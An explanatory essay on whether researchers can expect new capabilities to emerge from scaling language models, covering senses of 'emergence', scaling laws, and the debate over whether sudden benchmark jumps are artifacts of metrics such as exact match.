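# Are machine-learning researchers justified in expecting capabilities to emerge from large-scale training?

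## The belief in question and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of the best-known systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the output for any input. Researchers commonly make a network larger, collect more data, and train the network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. They expect the trained network to be able to do things that nobody programmed it to do, such as translating or doing arithmetic.

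Researchers often call the appearance of such abilities "emergence". The word covers several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

### How a model that predicts words can come to translate

Suppose a developer trains a network on a large collection of web pages. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One page, from a town library, gives the opening hours in English and then in French. The network receives the text as far as "La bibliothèque ouvre à" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The page continues with "neuf" (nine). Loss measures how badly a model predicts data. If the network gave "neuf" a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50%, the loss would have been about 0.7. The training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss,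 then goes on to the next piece of text.

This is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It is self-supervised, meaning that the training target comes from the data itself. Here the target is the next token, which is already in the text, so no person has to label it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that the cost of human labels had put a practical limit on earlier pretraining methods. Without the need for labels, a developer can train on as much text as the budget allows.

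In this example, the English half of the page gives the opening time as nine, so a network that has learned the link between "nine" and "neuf" will predict the French half better than one that has not. With enough bilingual pages in the data, the network lowers its loss partly by learning some translation, even though nobody set out to build a translator. Much of the expectation that useful abilities will appear rests on this kind of reasoning.

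Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A user can get it to translate by writing two English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a third English sentence, after which the model continues in French. This is called in-context learning, because the model does a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues describe its in-context learning as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

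Most products then go through post-training, in which the developer trains the base model on instructions, human ratings of its answers, or rewards for results that a program can check, such as code passing its tests. Post-training makes it harder to tell where an ability came from. If the developer includes translation exercises, the finished model's ability to translate was planned, even if the base model could already translate.

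Researchers measure how well the model translates by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, or metric. The same answer can get very different scores under different metrics. If the model gets nine of the ten tokens in a reference translation right, it scores zero under exact match, which counts an answer only if every token is right. It might score 0.9 under a partial-credit metric, which gives higher scores to answers that are closer to the right one.

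Test results can mislead in two other ways. The training data may have included the test sentences or close variants of them, a problem researchers call contamination. A single training run may also turn out unusually well or badly by chance. Each run starts from a random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different abilities.

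### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers usually measure the scale of a training run by the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a network of the usual design takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

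Researchers have found that loss on fresh text falls with scale in a regular way. They describe the regularity with a scaling law, a fitted formula that is usually a power law. In terms of training compute C it has the form

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

Here L is the loss, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because it comes from randomness in the data. For example, many sentences have more than one reasonable continuation.

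The table below uses invented but plausible constants, E = 1.7, a = 1 and b = 0.1, with C measured in units of 10^20 FLOP. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.70 | 6.7% |
| 10^22 | 2.33 | 9.7% |
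| 10^24 | 2.10 | 12.3% |
| 10^26 | 1.95 | 14.2% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. With b = 0.1, halving the part of the loss above E takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute. The size of the exponent therefore greatly affects how much training costs. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), a paper in the philosophy of science, reports that the exponent ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 in size in early work on vision, language and audio tasks.

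The formula has no term for translation or any other task. It predicts the average loss over all tokens, and a model can gain or lose an ability without its average loss changing much. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is in a passage where knowing how to translate helps, and that a model which learns to translate cuts its loss on those tokens from 6 to 1. Its average loss falls by 0.0005, which is too little to show in the table.

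*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, a 2023 paper that tries to extend scaling laws to tasks, acknowledges that the scaling law for loss "offers no assurance for task performance". According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), scale partly predicted a model's aggregate score across many tasks, but it was unclear whether anyone could reliably predict far in advance when a specific capability would appear.

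### The senses of "emergence"

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, looked at how researchers on language models use the term "emergent property". They found at least four uses and then split one of them into two more exact versions, which makes six definitions in all. A property may count as emergent because:

- **The model shows it without explicit training for it.** Bommasani and colleagues use the word in this way for GPT-3's in-context learning.
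- **The model learned it from the pretraining data.** Grammatical English is an example. Rogers and Luccioni remark that "learned properties" would do as a name, since learning from the data is what training is for.
- **Larger models have it and smaller ones do not.** Jason Wei and colleagues proposed this definition in 2022. On a test of three-digit addition, to take a case from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%.
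- **It appears sharply and at a scale that nobody foresaw.** On a test of modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on remainders, models stayed near chance up to roughly 10^22 FLOP and then improved quickly, in results that McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reproduces.
- **The training data held nothing relevant to it.** A model that translated a language without having met any dictionary, bilingual page or other text connecting that language to another would qualify. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no confirmed case.
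- **The data did contain it, but the developers were unaware of that.** ChatGPT can produce plausible (and often illegal) chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many transcripts of chess games are on the web.

If saying that a capability emerged means more than that the model learned it, it can mean four different things. The capability may be unplanned, meaning that the developers did not specifically train for it. It may be absent from the training data. It may be scale-dependent, meaning that the larger models in a family have it and the smaller ones do not. Or it may be an abrupt gain, meaning that performance rises from near chance to a high level over a small increase in scale or training time.

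In practice, a capability can have some of these properties without the others. Playing chess can be an unplanned ability, though chess moves are certainly in the data. Translation learned from the library pages could be unplanned and well represented in the data, and could improve a little with every increase in size. A researcher who trains a small network only on arithmetic may see it jump from chance to perfect scores late in training. That gain is abrupt, but the researcher planned for it and it didn't require a large model.

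The addition results appear to depend on scale, but they can't show whether the improvement is abrupt, because the series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni raise this objection to claims of sharpness in general, and think intermediate sizes would probably reveal a smooth transition. They also doubt how much scale-dependence proves. If a smaller and a larger model were both trained on material close to the test, the larger one should do better simply because it can store more of that material. A smaller model may also turn out to have the ability once someone finds the right way to prompt or train it.

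Their most demanding point is absence from the training data, which requires showing that nothing in the training text could have been the basis for the model's answer. This is impossible when the data is undisclosed, and Rogers and Luccioni found no adequate method in 2024 even for open models. A newly written test doesn't settle the matter either, because a question can be worded in a new way and still closely resemble something on the web. For most claims about capabilities, then, the evidence supports at most the term "unplanned".

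### Where the word comes from

Some of the confusion over the word "emergent" comes from its earlier scientific use, which dates from 1875. In *Resultants and Emergents*, the English philosopher George Henry Lewes divided effects into two kinds. A resultant is a sum or difference of its causes, as when two forces combine to give a planet its orbit. With an emergent, nobody can trace the steps from the causes to the effect. Lewes's example was water, which is unlike either oxygen or hydrogen. He thought a mathematical formula might some day express the hidden process, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". On this view, whether an effect is emergent depends on what people know, and the same could be true of an ability that surprises today's developers.

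The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its modern form in *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that we can therefore work out everything else from them. In large collections of particles, Anderson wrote, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Anderson's best example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it about 30 years before they did so. Papers on language models regularly cite the article for their notion of emergence, although McKenzie notes that the word does not appear in it. Anderson first used the word in print in 1981.

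A year later, Hopfield (1982) applied the term to neural networks in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, which described a model of memory built from many simple, equivalent units. Given part of a stored pattern, or a damaged version, the network settles into the complete pattern. No single unit holds the memory, and nobody programs the error correction. According to *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of his work, Hopfield used "emerge" in the physicist's sense, as when the rigidity of a solid arises from its atoms.

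By 2021 the emphasis had moved from parts and wholes to what the developer did. For Bommasani and colleagues, emergence means that behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". In their history of the field, programmers stopped specifying the procedure for a task with machine learning, the features of the data that matter with deep learning, and whole functions such as in-context learning with foundation models. Foundation models are their name for models that are trained on broad data and then put to many uses. This definition of emergence does not require a sudden jump or a minimum size.

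Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object that the field has lost the useful part of the concept. They say a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a shorter description, in terms of new large-scale variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the flow of water without following any molecule. The change does not have to be abrupt. They also separate "knowledge-out" emergence, where complex structure arises from simple parts under simple rules, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system draws its structure from a complex environment. Language models are of the knowledge-in kind, because the human writing they train on is already full of structure. A good benchmark score therefore cannot show emergence in this sense, and researchers have to look inside the network for the new description. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language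 Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), adopts the same standard and reports that most of the abilities usually listed as emergent have not been tested against it.

That standard is stricter than training large models requires. A developer who wants a translator can be right to expect one without knowing whether the network's internal structure has changed in any interesting way. Evidence about that structure matters when the developer wants to know whether the ability will carry over to new cases, or what the next model will do.

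### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two hypotheses that people may mean when they say they "believe in scaling". The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss falls as a power law as training compute grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new capabilities appear as loss falls. As they state it, the capabilities also appear unexpectedly, which is one reason they doubt that anyone could refute the strong hypothesis.

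A third idea, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis, has to connect the two. A model that predicts text it has never seen cannot be relying on memory alone and must have found regularities that summarise the data. Many researchers go a step further and infer that the best summaries are models of whatever produced the text, such as the rules of a game or the correspondence between English and French. Capabilities would follow from those models. The first step is fairly safe, but the second is an empirical claim about what networks learn, and it could fail for many tasks even if the weak hypothesis held for every model ever trained.

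The version of the claim in policy writing is close to the strong one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines the "Scaling Hypothesis" as the expectation that scale will remain a primary predictor and determinant of capabilities, and that larger versions of existing and foreseeable techniques will keep producing many capabilities beyond those of current systems. It also says that particular capabilities may change unexpectedly. These claims are consistent, because one can expect a larger model to do many new things without knowing which ones.

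Most evidence for the weak hypothesis is about loss curves. It supports the strong hypothesis only when combined with a measured relation between loss and task performance, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) notes that this relation can be complex and nonlinear.

### Believing that a capability will appear, and paying to find out

"Justified in expecting" is ambiguous too. A researcher may have good grounds for believing that a capability will appear, or good grounds for spending money to see whether it does, and the grounds for one can be much stronger than the grounds for the other.

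Suppose a training run costs $10 million and the ability it might produce would be worth $200 million. Leaving everything else aside, the run breaks even if the chance of success is 5%. At 10% it is a good bet, but the researcher who makes it should still believe that the ability will probably not appear. Conversely, a researcher who is 95% sure that a larger model will translate well has no case for training it if a smaller model with some purpose-made translation data would do the job for a tenth of the price.

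Justifying the belief requires evidence about forecasts. Before a training run, someone has to write down which specific task the model will be able to do, at what scale, and what score it will reach on a named metric. One successful forecast is weak evidence. A better test is what proportion of such forecasts come true, with the failures included, and whether forecasters do better than they would by extending the last few results. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use a range of metrics, so that nobody can choose a flattering metric afterwards.

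The more general belief, that a larger model will have some useful new ability, is easier to support. The relevant evidence is how often past increases in scale brought abilities that users valued, and how often they brought little. But the general belief is also easier to confirm by accident, because someone who tries enough tasks on a new model will find one on which it has improved. A fair test therefore requires choosing the tasks beforehand. If the claim is that scale caused the improvement, the comparison must also hold the data and post-training constant, since developers usually change them along with scale.

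Deciding whether to fund a large training run requires a different sort of evidence: a rough probability of success, the value of success, the cost, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Scaling laws help with some of this. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe how engineers test designs on small models and use the fitted curve to choose the network size and amount of data for the large run. A developer can therefore estimate the cost of reaching a given loss before committing to the run, but can only guess what that loss will mean for performance on tasks. A failed run may still be useful if researchers learn from it where an approach stops working.

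McKenzie compares language models with physics, where most new states of matter were found by serendipity. Language models are much less well understood, so McKenzie is not surprised that their new abilities are hard to predict. The history of physics is a reason to keep exploring, but it gives little support to forecasts of what the next experiment will find. McKenzie advises funding agencies to hold a portfolio of complementary approaches at different scales, which is very different from putting everything into the largest available run.

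The break-even calculation above also leaves out harm to other people. *Frontier AI Regulation* and the interim *International Scientific Report* both warn that harmful capabilities, as well as useful ones, may appear without notice. Uncertainty about what a run will produce makes it worth trying as an experiment, but it also prevents the developer from estimating that harm with any confidence.

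## Benchmark scores across model sizes

The dispute over sudden gains began with benchmark scores that developers had already published. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues reported that loss on fresh text fell smoothly as language models grew, while scores on some individual tasks jumped. The three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% come from their paper. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have reached only about a third at 175 billion parameters. According to Berti and colleagues, the paper also reported an abrupt rise in program synthesis, in which a model writes code from a description.

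### Early reports of sudden gains

In the same year Srivastava and colleagues released BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, along with a measure of how suddenly a family of models improves. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call it the emergence score. If y₁ to yₙ are the scores of the models from smallest to largest, then

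emergence score = ±(highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. The square root is roughly the typical step from one model to the next, so the result is the total rise divided by that step. The result is 3 for four models that score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and 8.5 for an example from Berti and colleagues in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The measure works badly on short series. The three addition scores get only 1.5, because there are only two steps between them and the large one pulls up the median.

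In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results of this kind from earlier papers. They looked for tasks on which a family of models scored near chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. They used five families for tests with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Family | Developer | Models listed | Largest (parameters) | Next largest (parameters) | Ratio of training compute |
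|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 175 billion | 13 billion | 14 |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 137 billion | 69 billion | 5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 43 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 66 |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 540 billion | 62 billion | 9 |

On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 and LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 (about 2 × 10^22 FLOP) and at 68 billion for LaMDA (about 10^23 FLOP). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance, while the smaller ones did no better than chance.

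Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, are more directly relevant to what researchers should expect. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model of much the same kind, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change, so the developers' diagnosis was wrong even though it sounded reasonable.

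"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also includes a classification of 210 BIG-Bench tasks, which two co-authors sorted by hand. They judged that 67 showed an emergent gain and 58 improved smoothly. On another 45, no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for reasons such as too few test questions or scores unrelated to model size. The sorting involved judgement. For example, identifying chemical elements from the periodic table was sorted as smooth, though Srivastava and colleagues had given it as an example of a breakthrough.

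Later papers often repeat the count from Wei's longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The list consists of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice exam MMLU, seven other tasks, and 12 methods of prompting or training that help only models above a certain size. The 137 items are therefore mostly test sets, and many must draw on the same skills. Of the 51 MMLU subjects, 44 are included because the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did well on them and the next smaller one, trained with a sixty-sixth of the compute, did not.

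Wei and colleagues called the tasks that no model could do "prime candidates for future emergence". These tasks included a set of Python programming problems. A later survey by Berti and colleagues cites a score of 93.7% on code generation for a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests were different, and the newer model differed in much besides size, but the expectation that models would learn to program was right.

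### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for the leaps: the models improved steadily, and the metric turned steady improvement into a sudden one.

Their argument starts from an assumption about loss. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability that the model gives to the right token is then

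p = e^(−loss)

and it rises smoothly as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens, that the metric is exact match, and that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens the results are as follows.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of right tokens in ten | Exact match |
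|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and is equally and independently likely to get each token right. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens on average but increases exact match by less than three percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds slightly fewer than two and increases exact match by about 80 points. A researcher who plots only exact match sees a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the model was improving throughout.

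A metric that counts wrong tokens doesn't have this effect. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. Under the same assumptions, this distance is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

A small test can also hide early progress. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.90. A test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of showing even one right answer. A zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task at all. Some tests in this dispute were very small. For example, the BIG-Bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has 32 questions.

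Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. A model usually scores 1 on a question if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.28 to 0.32 while that of the best wrong option falls from 0.31 to 0.29, the score goes from 0 to 1. But the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions switch from 0 to 1 at about the same model size. If some questions are much easier than others, they should switch at different sizes, and the average should climb gradually. The metric alone therefore explains less of a sudden jump on multiple-choice tests than on tests with long answers.

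The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the whole distortion depends on it. At the opposite extreme, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match equals p, so a jump in exact match would be a real jump in p. Actual arithmetic lies between these extremes, since one forgotten carry can spoil a single digit or several.

Even so, the model fits the addition scores surprisingly well. Taking logarithms of the formula for exact match gives

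−ln(accuracy) = L(N/c)^α

so minus the logarithm of accuracy should itself follow a power law in model size, whatever the length of the answer. For accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80%, it is 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. GPT-3's own sizes are 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The fall between the two smaller models corresponds to an exponent of about −0.9, and extending that trend to 175 billion gives an accuracy of 79%. Nobody published this as a forecast in advance, and fitting a curve to three rounded numbers afterwards proves little. Rounding alone would allow anything from 68% to 88%. But the apparent leap to 80% is at least compatible with a steady trend that was already under way.

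A smoother metric removes the sudden start but does not explain why addition improves so quickly with scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin reported exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in model size for loss in general, and all the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so size and compute grew in proportion. On this fit, skill at addition improved far faster with scale than prediction as a whole did. In Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the exponent determines how steep the climb is on a logarithmic axis, and a longer answer only moves the climb to a larger size.

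### Tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Under exact match, performance appeared to jump when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily. They also generated more test questions and found that all four models did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

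The experiment holds the models' answers fixed and changes only the scoring, so the difference between the two sets of curves must come from the metric. It provides less evidence about the shape of the improvement, because each curve has only four points and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest. A sharp bend between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters would look much like a gentle slope. Rogers and Luccioni's objection about missing sizes therefore also applies to claims that the improvement is smooth.

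Berti and colleagues have two further objections. One is that the graph showing all four models above chance has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more room than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They ask whether the rise to 100% is not a significant jump. It is for anyone who uses the models for arithmetic. But p^L predicts a large rise at the top of the range, so the rise is consistent with the metric explanation, though it does count against reading "mirage" to mean that nothing important happened.

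Their other objection is that edit distance may not measure arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 gets a good score because only one digit is wrong, though the answer is off by 7,000. Edit distance can also improve for reasons unrelated to adding. A model that has learned only that two four-digit numbers add up to a number with four or five digits will stop writing answers that are too long or too short, and its edit distance will fall. A smooth curve could therefore combine early progress on the form of an answer with later and faster progress on the sum itself. To rule this out, researchers would need to measure how well the model carries digits or does some other step in the calculation.

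*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) comes closer to such a measure, because its benchmark scores each step of a problem. Across 19 models, average scores on the whole benchmark stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a regression to all but the five best models and used it to predict how those five would do at each step. Its predictions were accurate for every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step was a simple division, which is unlikely to be a new ability for models of that size. The researchers think it more likely that errors add up over the steps, which is the p^L effect with steps in place of tokens, measured here on the reasoning itself.

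Schaeffer and colleagues could query only OpenAI's models directly, so they reanalysed published BIG-Bench results for other model families. They argued that if an ability really appears at some size, it should show up under any reasonable metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed a possible sudden gain for any task and model family, as measured by the emergence score. More than 92% of the gains that Wei had identified by hand were on two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score.

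The first of these results depends on the cut-off. Berti and colleagues report that a case needed an emergence score above 100 to count, and they think scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count too. Their example of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which most people would call a jump, has an emergence score of only 8.5. A family of models can reach 100 only if most of its members perform almost the same. The 92% figure does not depend on the cut-off, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If nearly all did, nearly all jumps would occur on those metrics whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so the same jumps could have appeared on the other metrics.

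They then took tasks on which LaMDA's scores seemed to jump under the multiple-choice metric and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right option. The jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three such tasks and say that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, had no jump under the multiple-choice metric either.

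Chance may also account for some of the reported cases. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. Multiplying these figures gives about 88,000 combinations, although they report a total of about a million. With so many curves, a few will rise sharply by chance.

Finally, the researchers set out to create jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then measured the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this share rose sharply at a certain network size. In two other experiments, they trained networks to classify handwritten characters or digits. Giving credit only if every image in a set was classified correctly again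 turned a smooth curve into a steep one.

These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but they can't show that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that it did so in every case, and they write that nothing in their paper should lead readers to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

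Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of metric in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance seemed to jump, they measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual score. On all six, loss fell across the smaller models while the score stayed near chance. The smaller models were improving in ways the usual score didn't reflect, much as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued.

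On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, however, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score rose sharply. The bend is clearest for converting words out of the phonetic alphabet. Wei describes it in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, as a large kink that breaks the earlier trend and would be hard to predict. Exact-match scoring can't have caused the bend, because loss does not depend on whether the whole answer is right.

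Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench offers, including several that give partial credit, and found a sharp rise at the same model size each time. One of those metrics was BLEU, a standard measure for translation. Berti and colleagues mention a similar result from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who saw BLEU rise suddenly on French-to-English translation.

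Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. It compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the model's output with those in a reference translation, and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If any rate is zero, the score is zero, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

This reply is much stronger for very short answers than for full sentences. If each word is right with probability p and errors are independent, a run of n words is right with probability p^n. BLEU takes the geometric mean over runs of one to four words, which gives p^2.5. At p = 0.5 that is 18%, compared with 0.1% for exact match on ten tokens. On full sentences, BLEU should therefore exaggerate a rise only moderately, and a long flat stretch followed by a leap would need some further cause.

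The best evidence that scores jump even under continuous metrics comes from multiple-choice tests, where the choice of metric was already a weaker explanation for the jumps. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) shows that gains on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, begin suddenly under both continuous and discontinuous metrics. Du et al. (2024) report the same for several tasks and link the start of the gains to a threshold in pretraining loss.

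A flat average may also hide two trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in six multiple-choice tests by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the easy questions rose and then dipped, while scores on the hard ones fell and then recovered. The average can stay near chance across many model sizes, then climb quickly when the two trends stop offsetting each other. In that case, scores were already changing among the smaller models, some for the worse, and neither a partial-credit metric nor a larger test would necessarily make the average rise steadily.

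The metric explanation is well supported for long answers scored by exact match, and arithmetic is the best-studied case. It is incomplete for multiple-choice questions. One multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, alone accounts for 51 of the 137 items on Wei's list.

### Whether partial credit matters to users

In the blog post, Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under softer metrics but argues that a sudden rise in exact match still matters if exact match is what people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

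All-or-nothing scoring suits arithmetic and computer programs, where one wrong token can stop a program from running. It suits translation less well. A translation of a library's opening hours with one clumsy word still tells the reader when the library opens, and a model that gets nine words in ten right is already fairly useful. The appropriate metric depends on what the user will do with the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they know of no research on whether people's own judgements of quality have a similar threshold.

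Wei also answers two objections to the graphs. Some critics say the jumps come from the logarithmic horizontal axis, but when Wei redrew one of the arithmetic graphs with a linear axis, the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others say any curve would look smooth with enough model sizes between the existing ones. Wei thinks this may be true but not very important, because a researcher who has results only from the sizes where performance is flat still can't predict the rise at larger sizes.

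The disagreement is therefore partly about prediction. A smooth curve for edit distance helps a developer only if it can be used to forecast the score that matters, even if, as the title of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper suggests, there was never anything surprising to explain. At the time of writing, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could make such forecasts for exact match or multiple-choice scores. In Quanta Magazine (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objects that Schaeffer and colleagues' paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

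For a researcher who has to decide what to expect from a larger model, this criticism matters more than whether a curve should be called "emergent". Under the p^L model, exact match is a poor measure to track early in a series of models, because it is still close to zero when the probability per token is already halfway to its target value. A developer who tracks that probability and uses a large enough test should get more warning. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* introduced emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly and immediately followed this with Schaeffer and colleagues' objection.

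### Thousands of models from a public leaderboard

All the evidence above comes from a few families of models, most of them from 2022 or earlier. Sun and Wang (2025) took a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six tests of general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, and 4,569 models on six harder tests. Sun and Wang fitted flexible curves that relate score to model size and allow for differences between network designs.

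Model size had a clear statistical effect on scores in all 12 tests, but the curves were gradual, and several were shaped like a U or a wave. None stayed flat at chance and then rose sharply. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three tests: following instructions, hard mathematics, and reasoning through long stories. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

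The result shows that sudden gains are not the usual pattern across models overall, but it is weaker evidence about what happens within a model family. If one family jumps at 3 billion parameters, another at 10 billion and a third at 30 billion, their average will rise more gradually than any of them did. The statistical method also fits curves that are smooth by design, so even a real jump would appear as a gradual rise.

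The thousands of entries on a leaderboard are also not all independent experiments, because many are slightly altered copies of the same base model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a later collection of the same kind, in which 124 models derive from a single base model with 1.5 billion parameters and another 90 from one with 4 billion. All the copies share whatever their base model learned in pretraining, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

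The declines at the largest sizes are the hardest result to interpret, because parameter count is a poor guide to how much training a model had. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) notes that the leaderboard lists parameter counts and scores but not training tokens, which its researchers had to collect by hand from developers' pages and papers. On the Korean benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher than EXAONE3.5-32B, a model more than twice its size, and the researchers attributed this to the Qwen model being trained on three times as many tokens. If a leaderboard included many old or briefly trained large models, scores plotted against parameters would fall at the largest sizes even if extra training compute always helped.

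### What a comparison of finished models can establish

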